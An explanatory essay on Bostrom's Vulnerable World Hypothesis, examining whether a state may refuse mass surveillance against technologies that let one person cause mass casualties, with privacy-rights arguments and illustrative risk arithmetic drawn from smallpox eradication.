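# Global governance of technologies that let one person cause mass casualties, and states that refuse surveillance safeguards

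## What the problem is and where it comes from

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed that at some level of technology, civilization will very probably suffer devastation unless policing or global governance becomes far stronger than it is today. This could happen, for example, if a technology let a single person, or a very small group, kill very large numbers of people. Each state would then have to stop people on its territory from misusing the technology, and a state that declined would leave people in every other country at risk.

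### Easy nukes

Bostrom introduces the idea with an alternative history of the atomic bomb. On 12 September 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard read a newspaper report of a speech in which Lord Rutherford dismissed useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". The remark annoyed him, and he thought of the nuclear chain reaction while out on a walk afterwards. Physicists later found that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard and expensive to make. In Bostrom's alternative history, anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass.

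In the imagined case, Szilard would want to keep the discovery secret. The real Szilard tried to talk colleagues out of publishing on fission, with partial success. But the imagined Szilard could not get physicists to stay silent without telling them why, and each explanation would spread the dangerous knowledge. Suppose he reaches President Roosevelt, and the US government bans nuclear physics outside a few secure laboratories. The physicists who lost their posts would wonder why, and some would guess right. Laboratory staff would let details slip, spies would carry the secret abroad, and scientists in other countries would make the same discovery on their own. Before long, any inventive science student could work it out.

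A ban on the materials would be difficult for a different reason, because they are everywhere. No society could give up metal. A government could outlaw glassmaking and seize windows and batteries, but shards would remain across the landscape for years, and people would hide batteries before police arrived. Bostrom thinks the political will for such a ban might exist after a few cities had been destroyed. Even so, in the scenario he calls optimistic, people flee the cities, society gives up electricity and glass, and police enforce the ban with paid informants, raids on homes and executions on the spot. In the pessimistic scenario, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can assemble one.

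The remaining option is deterrence, and the threat of punishment has to work on the few people who would destroy a city. A higher chance of capture might deter an extortionist, but even certain capture will not deter someone who expects to die in the attack or no longer cares what happens afterward.

The example is less far-fetched than it looks. Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, points out that a one-kilotonne explosion releases a little over four trillion joules, which would cost roughly $50,000 as wholesale electricity. The Manhattan Project, which built the first bombs, cost more than $20 billion in 2023 dollars. So energy was never the expensive part, and nobody in 1933 could have been sure that the rest would be so hard. Only nine states have nuclear weapons today, and as far as anyone knows no group outside a government has ever had one. Bostrom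 credits this partly to treaties and anti-proliferation efforts, but he thinks it was luck that the bomb turned out to be hard to make.

Nielsen gives some weight to the argument that if an easy recipe for catastrophe were possible, chance would already have produced it and nobody would be here to discuss it. But natural accidents try only a minute fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, while a researcher who understands the material can search in a chosen direction. This removes a reason for comfort, but it is not evidence that an easy recipe exists.

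### The hypothesis and its terms

The formal statement is conditional. If technological development continues, humanity will at some point reach capabilities that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless it has moved far enough out of what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. He defines that condition by three features:

1. States have limited capacity for preventive policing, that is, for surveillance and interception that stop an act before anyone carries it out. They cannot make it virtually impossible for a person or small group to do something illegal, even something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
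2. The world has limited capacity for global governance. No mechanism reliably solves coordination problems between states, least of all where they see vital security interests at stake.
3. Motives are diverse. Many people and states act largely from self-interest, and some few would act in ways that destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. These few are the "apocalyptic residual".

Even a well-run country with honest courts and competent police counts as "semi-anarchic", because murders still happen there. People can ordinarily live with that failure rate because one murderer can kill only a limited number of people.

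"Devastation" is defined as any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. With some eight billion people alive, 15 per cent is about 1.2 billion deaths. As a share of population, that is more than double the combined toll of the First World War, the Spanish flu and the Second World War. The economic threshold is also beyond anything on record. By the estimate Bostrom cites, the Great Depression cut world output by 15 per cent at most, and the world economy recovered most of that loss fairly soon.

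Bostrom sets the bar lower than human extinction, though he often focuses on extinction in his other work and mentions a version of the hypothesis that uses it. He does this because he wants to ask whether the results of carrying on as now would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic change. Someone deeply suspicious of government surveillance might still accept a great deal more of it if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of a whole region.

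### Type-1 vulnerabilities

Bostrom calls easy nukes a Type-1 vulnerability, in which a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that, in the semi-anarchic default condition, the apocalyptic residual is extremely likely to cause devastation. His other types cover technologies that give powerful actors a strong incentive to cause devastation (Type-2a), tempt many people into small harms that add up to it (Type-2b), or carry a hidden danger that causes it by accident (Type-0).

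The easier a technology is to use, the less destructive each use has to be for the technology to qualify. If a team of five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotonnes, most cities would probably survive, and the technology might not qualify. If the same team needed a year to make a pathogen that could kill billions from one release, it would qualify, because a single success anywhere would be enough. When each attack does less harm, a larger number of attackers can together cause as much harm without knowing of one another, as in the easy-nukes story, where hundreds of people each destroy one city.

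No lone attacker has ever killed a million people, but even a technology that made this possible would have to be used that way about 1,200 times to reach the 15 per cent threshold for a Type-1 technology. Whether that many attacks would happen depends on the size of the residual. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to it, which would mean more than 8,000 people worldwide. He offers no measurement for that figure. He bases it on the general observation that people vary so much that some fraction would choose any act, however reckless or self-defeating, out of hatred, revenge, delusion or curiosity. He also notes that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons.

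The worry is much older than the terminology. The entry on the hypothesis at the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, cites Bertrand Russell's 1945 House of Lords speech on the atomic bomb as an early version. Russell had war between states in mind. Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, focused on the lone attacker in *Why the future doesn’t need us* (Joy, 2000). He contrasted the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons of the twentieth century, which took rare materials or large-scale activity to produce, with genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. He thought knowledge alone would be enough to cause mass destruction with these newer technologies, and coined the phrase "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Bostrom mostly made the idea more precise. Nielsen calls Bostrom's paper the first in-depth analysis of the idea that he knows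 of.

A recent restatement of the problem, Dario Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), argues that mass killing needs both motive and ability, which have rarely been found in the same person. Someone able to release a plague today is probably disciplined, with a doctorate in molecular biology and a career to lose. Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, fears that AI systems will give the ability to people who have only the motive. The best objection, in his view, is that most would-be killers are disturbed individuals who may lack the patience for months of laboratory work, and that disease is a poor weapon for anyone who wants to choose the victims or avoid becoming one. This is a reason to think that fewer people pose the danger than a count of violent people would suggest. Amodei does not want to rely on it, because a single person with the motive would be enough.

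Shrinking the residual would also help less than one might expect. Nobody knows how destructive a new technology of this kind would be, so nobody knows how many willing users it would take to cause devastation. Bostrom suggests spreading the uncertainty about that number evenly over several orders of magnitude, so that a technology that needs ten willing users is about as likely as one that needs a hundred or a thousand. Halving the residual reduces it by only 0.3 orders of magnitude. If the uncertainty covers three orders, that prevents devastation in a tenth of cases, and if it covers six, in a twentieth. Bostrom therefore estimates that halving the residual would cut Type-1 risk by perhaps 5 or 10 per cent.

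### One gap inside states and another between them

Bostrom rejects giving up technological development altogether as unrealistic and disastrous, though he favours slowing particular dangerous lines of research and speeding up protective ones. If the technology arrives anyway, and some people will always want to use it, the remaining option is to stop them before they do.

Ordinary criminal law mostly acts after the event. This is tolerable for murder, and even for carbon emissions, where the damage builds up slowly and the authorities can catch polluters later, but not for an attack that kills millions before anyone opens an investigation. A Type-1 vulnerability therefore calls for more reliable preventive policing than any state now has. How feasible that is would depend on the technology: how long the preparations take, how visible they are, and whether an observer could tell them apart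 from innocent activity. Bostrom believes that a state making full use of existing surveillance technology could already deal with a considerable part of the Type-1 range. In the extreme case he describes, the "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears cameras and microphones.

Even if one country managed all this, its police would have no authority across the border, and a contagious disease released there would not stay there. The gap inside states is therefore only half of the problem, because a government that closes it at home remains as exposed as before to neighbours that have not. Bostrom sees a small version of this in the existing controls on dangerous pathogens. Some countries vet the people who handle them, but nothing coordinates the rules worldwide, so a bad actor can look for a country with laxer ones.

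Closing the gap between states is a different kind of task, because a government may be able to monitor its population but have reasons not to. Bostrom argues that the world would need a way to secure cooperation even from states with strong incentives to break an agreement or never to sign one. *How vulnerable is the world?* (2021), a later essay by Bostrom and van der Merwe for a general audience, lists three arrangements that might secure it, without choosing among them: a world government, a sufficiently powerful single state, or a very robust system of cooperation between states. The record on problems of this sort is mixed. Decades of fear of nuclear war produced only limited disarmament, but the Montreal Protocol dealt successfully with the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

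Bostrom imagines a biotechnology so powerful that a single malicious use could start a pandemic and kill billions of people. Nearly every state adopts continuous surveillance or some other safeguard that prevents misuse with almost perfect reliability. One state refuses, perhaps because it values personal freedom too highly or because its constitution gives citizens a right to privacy. Bostrom calls such a state a "delinquent member of the international community", however well it governs itself otherwise. His example raises the questions of what other states may demand of it and whether they have any means of getting it.

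Bostrom leaves open whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. The hypothesis would be hard to settle because it covers every technology that anyone might ever develop and, as Nielsen observes, is not testable in the usual way. Nielsen contrasts it with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that capabilities that make ruin near-inevitable are extremely unlikely to appear even if governance stays as it is. He treats the two as ends of a continuum, and he thinks most people who work on advanced technology assume the friendly end without having argued for it.

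Bostrom says that the hypothesis gives a reason to build both the surveillance and the global authority, with a strength roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He does not conclude that anyone should build them, and he deliberately leaves most of the reasons against them out of his paper. Bostrom and van der Merwe likewise offer "no judgment" on the balance. The economist Robin Hanson objected to this approach in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He accepted a search for benefits of stronger governance that others had missed, but he wanted an equal search for drawbacks that others had missed. His objection is fair as far as it goes, because an argument that counts only the reasons for a policy can show that they deserve weight, but not that they outweigh the reasons against it.

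## The argument that no state may refuse

Bostrom gives the refusing state a single paragraph and gets from the pandemic example to the word "delinquent" in a few sentences. Anyone who wants to defend such a state has to know which step to attack, so it helps to separate them:

1. One malicious use of the technology, anywhere, could start a pandemic that kills billions of people, most of them in other countries.
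2. Because a single success is enough, every state has to prevent misuse on its territory with nearly perfect reliability.
3. Only continuous surveillance and control of the population can do this, or "whatever other mechanisms" work equally well.
4. No state may impose a risk of this size on people in other states.
5. So a state that declines the necessary safeguards wrongs other states, even if it declines in order to protect personal freedom or a constitutional right to privacy.

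Bostrom stipulates premise 1 by imagining a pathogen for which it is true. Premise 2 depends on this more than it may appear to, because the lack of a second chance is the reason for demanding near perfection from states. If a release killed thousands of people but health authorities could then contain it, a state that stopped nine plots in ten would have done its neighbours a great deal of good, and few people would call it delinquent for missing the tenth.

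Some people think premise 3, a claim about what works, is false. An essay from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, calls the belief that advanced surveillance can create perfect security the "Minority Report Fallacy", and points out that mass surveillance failed to prevent terrorist attacks from Boston to Paris. Those programmes came nowhere near putting a camera on every person, so we can infer little from their failures about what a far more intensive system could do. But if the essay is right about the limits of surveillance, complying states could not meet the standard either. They would also expose everyone else to some risk, and the refusing state would differ from them only in degree.

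Bostrom never states premise 4, though he needs it to conclude that a dangerous omission is wrong. He calls the risk an "externality", the economist's word for a cost that one party's conduct imposes on others. People impose risks on strangers all the time, for example by driving. This seems acceptable because the risk is small and the strangers drive too. In Bostrom's scenario, the risk is enormous, and nearly every other state has already stopped imposing it. Foreigners would bear the risk created by the refusing state's privacy rules and get nothing in return.

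I expect readers in a democracy to disagree most about the constitutional right to privacy in the conclusion. A constitution is an arrangement between a government and its own people. A family may agree never to let strangers into the house, but that agreement does not settle what they owe the neighbours when a fire starts in the kitchen. If constitutional privacy is like this agreement, a state cannot use it to answer foreigners. It would be a much better answer if the constitution recorded a moral claim that people have against everyone, including foreigners.

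### Pirates and principled refusals

Bostrom compares the refusing state to a "failed state" whose lack of internal control makes it a haven for pirates and international terrorists. He adds that the refusing state would put a far larger risk on the rest of the world than a failed state does.

The comparison is right about people outside the country. In both cases, private individuals do the harm, the government fails to stop them, and many of the victims live elsewhere. The reason for the government's failure doesn't make those victims any safer. A ship's crew off a lawless coast is in the same danger whatever made the coast lawless, and an engineered disease is just as harmful to someone who catches it if it came from a country with well-functioning courts. The legal duty to prevent cross-border harm rests on the same idea.

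The comparison with a failed state fits the refusing government less well. A failed state cannot police its territory, so other states can help by sending money, trainers or patrol ships. A refusing state has competent police but has decided not to use them for this surveillance, and training will not change that decision. The refusing state is more responsible for the risk because it could have acted otherwise. But it can also do many things that a failed state cannot, such as vetting laboratory staff, arresting a suspect whom another country has identified, and keeping a promise to do both. A plotter there still has to get past an ordinary police force, which a failed state may not have.

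Other states may also have less evidence of harm to point to than shipowners, who can count the vessels they have lost to pirates, because the refusing state may not contain a single plotter. *D4.10 Synthesis report from WP4*, a research report from the European University Institute, ties the case for protective measures to the size and imminence of the threat, and holds that preventive operations need greater justification than prosecutorial ones. Bostrom's pandemic is about as large as a threat can be, but he does not say how imminent it is. He would answer that once an attack is imminent, it is too late to build safeguards. This is a good answer for a pathogen that could kill billions, but people can give it for any disaster they fear, so it needs strong evidence that the dangerous technology exists.

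The failed-state comparison leaves out the possibility that a state might care about the risk as much as any other and still refuse because it doesn't believe a particular technology is that dangerous. Nobody seriously doubts that the pirates are there, but experts may well disagree about whether a new laboratory technique would let one person start a pandemic. Bostrom himself notes that governments may be unable to circulate the explanation widely because it would help attackers. A parliament could then face a demand to suspend a constitutional right on evidence that most of its members are not allowed to read. Some of the governments making the demand might also be rivals with their own reasons to want the country opened up.

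### What the argument leaves open

In the passage at issue, Bostrom claims only that mass surveillance would be necessary given a biotechnology so powerful that one malicious use could kill billions. Critics sometimes treat him as an advocate of worldwide surveillance today, and a commenter on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay on the EA Forum, rightly objected that his claim is much narrower. If no such technology exists, premise 1 is false and no state is delinquent for refusing surveillance.

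However, Bostrom's remarks on timing complicate this condition. A reliable surveillance system would take many years to build, but the warning might come only days or even hours before it was needed. In some scenarios, therefore, the system would have to be in place before the technology is invented. He suggests that states could build the capacity and leave most of it unused, though he admits that even a system on standby would make oppression more likely. If a state declines to build one against a danger that nobody has yet found, the five steps do not show that it is wrong, because the first step is still a guess. Other states would need a separate argument about how probable the danger is and how much a country should give up to prepare for it.

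The phrase "whatever other mechanisms" also lets a state meet its duty by getting the same protection in a different way. Imagine a democracy whose constitution forbids blanket monitoring. Its police may not put cameras in homes or track people without a specific reason to suspect them. But it licenses every laboratory able to work with dangerous organisms, checks the backgrounds of the people who work there, and lets only a few closely watched companies make DNA to order. Bostrom recommends measures of this kind as partial protection.

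Whether this democracy is delinquent depends on the technology. The licences may work as well as cameras in every home, and affect far fewer people, if an attacker needs a well-equipped laboratory or made-to-order DNA, but they stop nobody if the recipe works with household materials. Bostrom thinks a single technology could be usable only by specialists with particular equipment for several years, when screening them would gain time, and eventually be usable by an average person. The democracy could therefore meet its obligations at first and later become delinquent without changing any law.

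Finally, Bostrom says that other states would have "ground for complaint", which is a fairly mild expression. A person whose neighbour has a dangerous chimney may demand repairs and warn the rest of the street, but the danger alone does not give them the right to break in and rebuild it. To justify coercion, other states would also need to show that milder means had failed, that force would work, and that it would not cause something worse. The last of these could be very hard to show if the refusing state had nuclear weapons.

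Bostrom also writes, in stronger terms, that an effective global institution "could compel" every state to cut its emissions, a case he considers similar. For the vulnerable world hypothesis, he says, it would be enough if one dominant superpower could impose a scheme on everyone else in a dire emergency. But he is describing what would prevent devastation, and he says explicitly that the necessary capacity need not work by fully legitimate means. This leaves open who would be entitled to use it.

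### Whether people have a moral right to privacy

If premises 1 to 3 are true, the refusing state's best defence is probably that its citizens have a moral right not to be watched. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu deny that this right exists. Their book *Unfit for the Future* (2012) argues that human morality evolved for life in small groups and cannot cope with climate change or weapons of mass destruction. Their main remedy is moral enhancement, which means changing people's moral dispositions biologically. Gordon and Ragonese's *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* describes the underlying worry as the harm that a "morally corrupt minority" could do with enhanced cognitive powers, which is close to Bostrom's apocalyptic residual. Surveillance is a side issue in *Unfit for the Future*. According to *Book review: Unfit for the Future* (2012), a post on Kaj Sotala's website,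 Persson and Savulescu hold that people should be ready to give up privacy to stop terrorists with weapons of mass destruction, and they reject the moral right to privacy in four pages.

Persson and Savulescu have since defended those pages at greater length in *The Impossibility of a Moral Right to Privacy* (2022). They define the right narrowly, as one that would forbid other people to learn things that someone wants to keep private or share only with a chosen few. They argue that a right against someone corresponds to an obligation on that person, and that people can only have obligations about things under their voluntary control. Looking through a window is an action, but the resulting belief is an effect that the world has on the observer, rather like an emotion. They conclude that nobody can be obliged not to acquire the information, so there is no right to privacy in this sense. People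 can still have rights against particular means of getting information, such as breaking into a house, and against particular uses of it, such as blackmail.

Persson and Savulescu add a thought experiment about God, which they consider close to conclusive. If people had a right to privacy, an all-knowing being would constantly violate it and so could not be morally perfect. Yet Christians who believe in this right see no contradiction in their idea of God.

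Lundgren (2025) replies in *God and the Possibility of a Moral Right to Privacy* that if describing an all-knowing being were enough to refute a right to privacy, one could refute any right by describing an agent who conflicts with it. And if God exists and can choose not to know things, a perfectly good God would look away whenever looking would violate someone's right. If God still knew something private, something more important would have overridden the right. At most, the argument seems to show that other considerations can override privacy, which Lundgren points out is hardly controversial.

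One can also reject the narrow definition. *The ethical application of biometric facial recognition technology* connects privacy to autonomy through people's right to decide whom to exclude from their private sphere, a right they hold against the state as well as other individuals. On this account, respecting privacy means refraining from watching and recording, which people can plainly control.

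But this dispute matters less to the refusing state than it seems. A monitoring requirement consists almost entirely of ways of getting information and uses of it. The state makes people wear a device or puts sensors in their homes, then uses what it learns to interrupt or arrest them. Persson and Savulescu accept, at least for the sake of argument, that people have rights over their bodies and property, so even on their theory a citizen could object to a compulsory camera around the neck. In an earlier reply to a critic, *The Irrelevance of a Moral Right to Privacy for Biomedical Moral Enhancement*, they also say that the common good may justify legal rights to privacy even if there is no moral right to it.

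That reply includes an analogy that fits the licensing democracy: owning a weapon harms nobody, but the risk that some owners will use their weapons to violate other people's rights may justify legal limits on ownership. The same reasoning supports strict laboratory licences, which restrict a harmless possession because a few people might misuse it, and it could also support blanket monitoring if the risk were great enough. Persson and Savulescu would presumably ask whether the democracy's ban on monitoring still serves the common good. There is no reason to give up the ban if the licences prevent misuse, but if they don't, the ban is no longer justified, at least once the common good includes the people it endangers abroad.

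In another of their examples, they suggest that someone may have a moral obligation to submit to fatal torture if this is the only way to save a million innocent people from the same fate, though they see no need for a law about it because the situation will almost never arise. If this is right, it follows easily that people have an obligation to put up with cameras if that is the only way to save billions. A defender of the licensing democracy would deny that cameras are the only way.

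In the same reply, Persson and Savulescu think a state may outlaw stalking because nobody would take the trouble to follow a person around for long unless they were planning something that person would not agree to. But *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) reports that AI has dramatically cut the cost and labour of sustained surveillance at scale. When watching someone is almost free, a government's surveillance of a person is no longer much evidence that it has plans against them in particular, and a government that does have such plans is no longer held back by the cost.

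### Privacy as a condition of self-government

The defence of privacy in Lever (2015), *Democracy, Privacy and Security*, starts from democracy rather than the individual. Lever argues that protecting anonymity, confidentiality, seclusion and intimacy limits the competition for power, and so helps people with incompatible beliefs to see and treat each other as equals. The losers of a democratic election must be able to regroup and try again, and it is hard to see how they could do so if the government were able to watch every meeting. Persson and Savulescu's argument does not apply to this defence, because the defence does not depend on whether acquiring a belief can wrong anyone.

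Her account also explains why a vote in favour of monitoring would not settle the matter. *‘Personal Health Surveillance’*, which is about monitoring people's health through mobile devices, argues that surveillance of a whole population needs a democratic mandate but must also be proportionate, because even a well-meant programme with majority support can lead to serious abuse. Preventing billions of deaths would pass almost any test of proportionality, but a government would probably have to argue from a small and disputed chance of preventing them, which might not pass.

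Some philosophers would object even to a system that nobody ever abused. Robert Sparrow's *Better living through chemistry* discusses Savulescu and Persson's hypothetical "God machine", which would intervene only when someone chose to act immorally. Sparrow draws on Philip Pettit's idea of freedom as non-domination, on which people are unfree when someone else has unchecked power to interfere with them, even if that person never uses it. A decent person living under the God machine would never notice it but might still be unfree. Bostrom's worldwide monitoring is similar, since it leaves people alone until they do something suspicious. Sparrow allows that moral enhancement could in theory be justified overall despite a threat to freedom, so this objection counts against monitoring but doesn't rule it out.

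Nielsen asks whether careful design could reduce this drawback. He would like to see "provably beneficial surveillance", which would suppress catastrophic risks while guaranteeing liberties at least as good as those people have now, by mathematical proof where possible and by very strong practical safeguards elsewhere. He is encouraged that people have hardly tried to do this. Most surveillance systems have had almost no outside oversight, and their designers put the regime's interests first. A state would have much weaker grounds for refusing such a system if someone built it, but the idea is still a research question and no design exists yet.

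Self-government only partly supports the refusing state, because its citizens may decide together to run a risk themselves but not on behalf of foreigners, who face the same pandemic and have no vote. The same point counts against the states making the demand, because a monitoring requirement that they drafted would subject the democracy's citizens to a power those citizens never approved. Lever holds that no government may use its powers in ways that citizens or their representatives have not approved, and it is difficult to see why a group of foreign governments would be exempt.

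The licensing democracy fares rather well here, because its opposition can still meet in private and its scientists accept the checks when they take the job. But Lever's discussion of British pubs suggests that even licences need some care. Some police forces tried to make surveillance cameras a condition of a licence to sell alcohol. Lever objects that this treats all pubs alike, although a small pub where the regulars know each other is less of a threat than a large anonymous one and has more privacy to lose. A government that imposed the rules for a high-security virus laboratory on a school science room would make the same mistake.

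### Who pays for the protection

If one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, as Bostrom roughly guesses, a government has to watch a million people to find one of them. The other 999,999, who have done nothing wrong and intend no harm, may reasonably ask why they should lose their privacy because of a stranger.

Bostrom suggests that without universal monitoring, frightened governments might use unreliable indicators to lock up anyone who seemed more than 1 per cent likely to try to destroy a city. At that threshold, up to 99 of every 100 prisoners would be innocent. He expects that the public would still support this policy after the loss of a few great cities. He is predicting this, not recommending it, and he can use the prediction to answer a state that refuses surveillance. A country without good surveillance may end up treating innocent people much worse in a crisis.

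The post on Kaj Sotala's website describes a slower kind of harm. Some people have desires that others find repellent but would never act on them. If everyone could see these desires, employers and neighbours would shun them, because most people care more about avoiding a possible harm than about being fair. Others would notice and behave more cautiously, until ordinary conduct began to look suspicious too. The post concludes that the suffering might easily outweigh that caused by several nuclear terrorist attacks. This is hard to assess but at least arguable. Bostrom's definition of devastation starts at 1.2 billion deaths, and the suffering is much less likely to outweigh a loss on that scale, so the objection has most force against monitoring that targets smaller dangers.

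How a state spreads the burden matters as well as how heavy it is. Lever argues that racial profiling is harder to justify than random or universal searches because it puts the burden of everyone's security mainly on a disadvantaged group. This kind of fairness is a reason to watch everybody, but keeping the total burden low means watching as few people as possible. Laboratory licensing does reasonably well on both counts because it affects a small group, whose members the government selects for their chosen work rather than their ancestry.

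The remaining conflict is between two groups, neither of which has agreed to what the other wants. Refusal exposes people everywhere to some chance of dying in a pandemic, while monitoring is certain to reduce the privacy of everyone in the refusing state. If licensing already stops nearly every attack, blanket monitoring would take privacy from millions of people for very little extra safety, and the other states would be wrong to insist on it. If an attacker doesn't need a laboratory, people in the monitored countries have a much stronger complaint. They have given up their own privacy to prevent a pandemic, and the democracy's citizens benefit from this sacrifice even though their state's refusal could make it useless.

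## How much risk one unmonitored state adds

One state's refusal might undo everyone else's efforts, or it might hardly matter. A short formula helps to tell these cases apart. Let E be the number of successful attacks that the world should expect over some long period, such as fifty years:

E = r × a × Σ nᵢ(1 − sᵢ)

In this formula, r is the share of people who would attack if they could, and a is the chance that such a person succeeds if nobody stops them. Each state i has a population nᵢ and monitoring reliability sᵢ, which is the share of attackers it stops in time. The sum covers every state. If people act independently, the chance that no attack succeeds during the period is about e^(−E), which is 37 per cent when E is 1 and 99 per cent when E is 0.01. The inputs below are illustrative because the technology is imaginary.

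### An easy technology and a hard one

If one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, as Bostrom guesses, a world of 8.2 billion people has 8,200 attackers. Suppose the technology is so easy to use that every attempt succeeds unless somebody stops it (a = 1). If every state monitors its people with 99.9 per cent reliability, about 8 attackers still get through, and the world has roughly one chance in 3,600 of avoiding an attack. A state of 10 million people that stops nobody adds 10 more successful attackers. That is more than half of the new total, from about an eighth of one per cent of the world's population. The state's refusal still makes little difference to the risk, because a catastrophe would be almost certain even if it monitored its people as reliably as the others.

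To hold the total risk to 1 per cent, every state would have to stop about 99.99988 per cent of attackers, missing only about one in 800,000. A single unmonitored town of 10,000 people would use up that 1 per cent by itself. Bostrom is right that, with a technology this easy, the world could not accept a refusal by "even a single state".

Now suppose the technology is much harder to use, so that only one attempt in 10,000 succeeds.

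| | Every attempt succeeds | One attempt in 10,000 succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Expected attacks with no monitoring anywhere | 8,200 | 0.82 |
| Expected attacks with 99.9% reliability everywhere | 8.2 | 0.00082 |
| Added by an unmonitored state of 10 million | 10 | 0.001 |
| Reliability needed everywhere for a 1% total risk | 99.99988% | 98.8% |
| Unmonitored people who would use up that 1% | 10,000 | 100 million |

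With no monitoring anywhere, the harder technology still gives a 56 per cent chance of at least one attack, so states have good reason to monitor. But they can now tolerate one state's refusal, which adds a risk of 0.1 per cent. If monitoring in the other states is 99.9 per cent reliable, the total risk stays below 0.2 per cent. The refusing state still accounts for more than half of that remaining risk, because its share depends on how well the others monitor, not on how hard the technology is. Its neighbours could fairly complain about that share, though its government could fairly reply that the total is small.

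A state can also reduce its contribution by making attacks harder, which lowers *a* on its territory. If the licensing democracy's rules for laboratories and DNA orders cut an attacker's chance of success to one in 10,000, they protect other countries as much as monitoring that catches 99.99 per cent of attackers would.

Governments would probably have to decide before anyone knew how hard the technology was. Bostrom's method for estimating the effect of a smaller residual also works here. Suppose *a* could lie anywhere between one in a million and 1, with each tenfold step equally likely. One state's refusal then adds more risk when the other states monitor more reliably. If their monitoring is 99.9 per cent reliable, the refusal raises the chance of at least one attack from about 19 to about 25 per cent. At 99.99988 per cent, it raises the chance from less than 0.1 to about 21 per cent.

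### Attackers who move

The calculation so far assumes that attackers stay in their own countries. But a person who cannot prepare an attack in a monitored country has a reason to move to an unmonitored one. If 1 per cent of the 8,190 attackers elsewhere reach the refusing state, about 82 people join the 10 already there. With the harder technology, that state's contribution to the risk rises from 0.001 to about 0.009. If all 8,190 reach it, the chance of an attack returns to 56 per cent, the same as if no state monitored anyone.

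The refusing state could prevent much of this by vetting foreigners who want to work in its laboratories, which wouldn't require watching its own citizens. Other states could also look for suspicious departures. With these checks, a refusing state would be far less dangerous than one that left its border open to anybody.

Economists call a collective task a weakest-link problem if its success depends on whoever does least. *Public good agreements under the weakest‐link technology* describes an example from the economist Jack Hirshleifer, in which people build dykes around an island and the lowest dyke determines how well the island is protected. As long as attackers stay put, the risk is instead the sum of the leaks from every state, as in the formula above. A country of 1.4 billion people whose monitoring is 99 per cent reliable would let 14 attackers through, more than the 10 from the refusing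 state. Once attackers can travel freely to wherever monitoring is poorest, the situation becomes much more like a weakest-link problem.

### What smallpox shows about the last country

Scott Barrett, an economist who studies international cooperation, sorts global public goods by how many countries must help provide them (Anomaly 2009, a review of Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?*). One capable country could deflect an asteroid for everybody. Slowing climate change takes many countries, but Monaco and Montenegro emit too little to matter. Eradicating polio takes every country. Monitoring for the easy technology would also take every country, because even Monaco's roughly 40,000 residents would produce 0.04 expected attacks if nobody monitored them, four times the allowance for the whole world.

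Weakest-link problems may not solve themselves, even though the last country to act knows that the outcome depends on it and shares in the benefit. Barrett's *Global Disease Eradication* shows why with a mathematical model. A disease dies out in a country once the vaccinated share of the population reaches 1 − 1/R₀, where R₀ is the number of people whom one case would infect if nobody were immune. For polio, R₀ is about 6, so the threshold is about 83 per cent. Eradication requires every country to reach the threshold, but the last country counts only the benefit to its own people, and its neighbours' vaccinations weaken its reason to act by making infection less likely there. Barrett concludes that an agreement to eradicate a disease may need international enforcement even when the global benefits exceed the costs.

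The refusing state's interests could similarly differ from the world's. With the easy technology they hardly differ, because 10 expected attacks would doom its own citizens too. With the harder one, suppose a successful attack would kill half of humanity. A one-in-a-thousand risk of an attack then means about 4 million expected deaths worldwide, but only about 5,000 among the state's own 10 million people, probably fewer than would die on its roads in fifty years. Its voters could reasonably accept that risk to keep their privacy, though people elsewhere could just as reasonably object.

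Eradicating smallpox required every country to succeed, and they all did. The last case occurred in October 1977 (Miller, Barrett and Henderson, *Control and Eradication*). Barrett (2007), in *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, puts the global benefits at more than 400 times the campaign's costs. The Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, calculates that the United States saves enough on vaccination and treatment to recover its entire contribution to the campaign every 26 days.

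Even so, the campaign nearly failed. Barrett recounts that the World Health Organization approved the initial budget by only two votes, and that donors together gave less than $200,000 a year in cash during the first seven years. Some countries could not eliminate the disease without help. The International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) says that success may have depended on a break in Sudan's long civil war, which the World Health Organization had no authority to stop. The weak link can also be smaller than a country. *Economics of eradication vs control of infectious diseases* (Barrett, 2004) suggests that in the campaign against polio it might be the Nigerian state of Kano. Similarly, a national government that agreed to monitoring might barely control some of its provinces.

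A monitoring requirement would be harder to sustain than smallpox eradication in several ways. Vaccinators could miss some people and still succeed, and they could recover from setbacks. Smallpox returned to Botswana from South Africa after being eliminated there, and was still eradicated. The pandemic Bostrom describes allows no second attempt. Countries could also stop vaccinating once the virus was gone, whereas they would have to keep monitoring as long as the technology remained dangerous. And a determined attacker might seek out the country with the worst police, whereas a virus doesn't choose where it spreads.

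### False alarms and pre-emptive detention

A monitoring system needs to avoid flagging innocent people as well as catch attackers reliably. If it wrongly flags one person in 10,000, it flags 820,000 innocent people worldwide. Even if it also catches all 8,200 attackers, it flags about 100 innocent people for every attacker. A flagged person is then about 1 per cent likely to be an attacker, which is roughly the level at which Bostrom thinks frightened governments might resort to detention.

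These figures assume one check per person. A system that watched people continuously would have many chances to flag each person by mistake. If it wrongly flagged one person in 10,000 each day, independently of other days, it would flag some 290 million innocent people at least once in a year. Designers could reduce that number by requiring stronger evidence for an alarm, but the system would then miss more attackers. A system allowed to miss only one attacker in 800,000 would probably have to react to very faint signs, so a false alarm rate of one in 10,000 looks optimistic.

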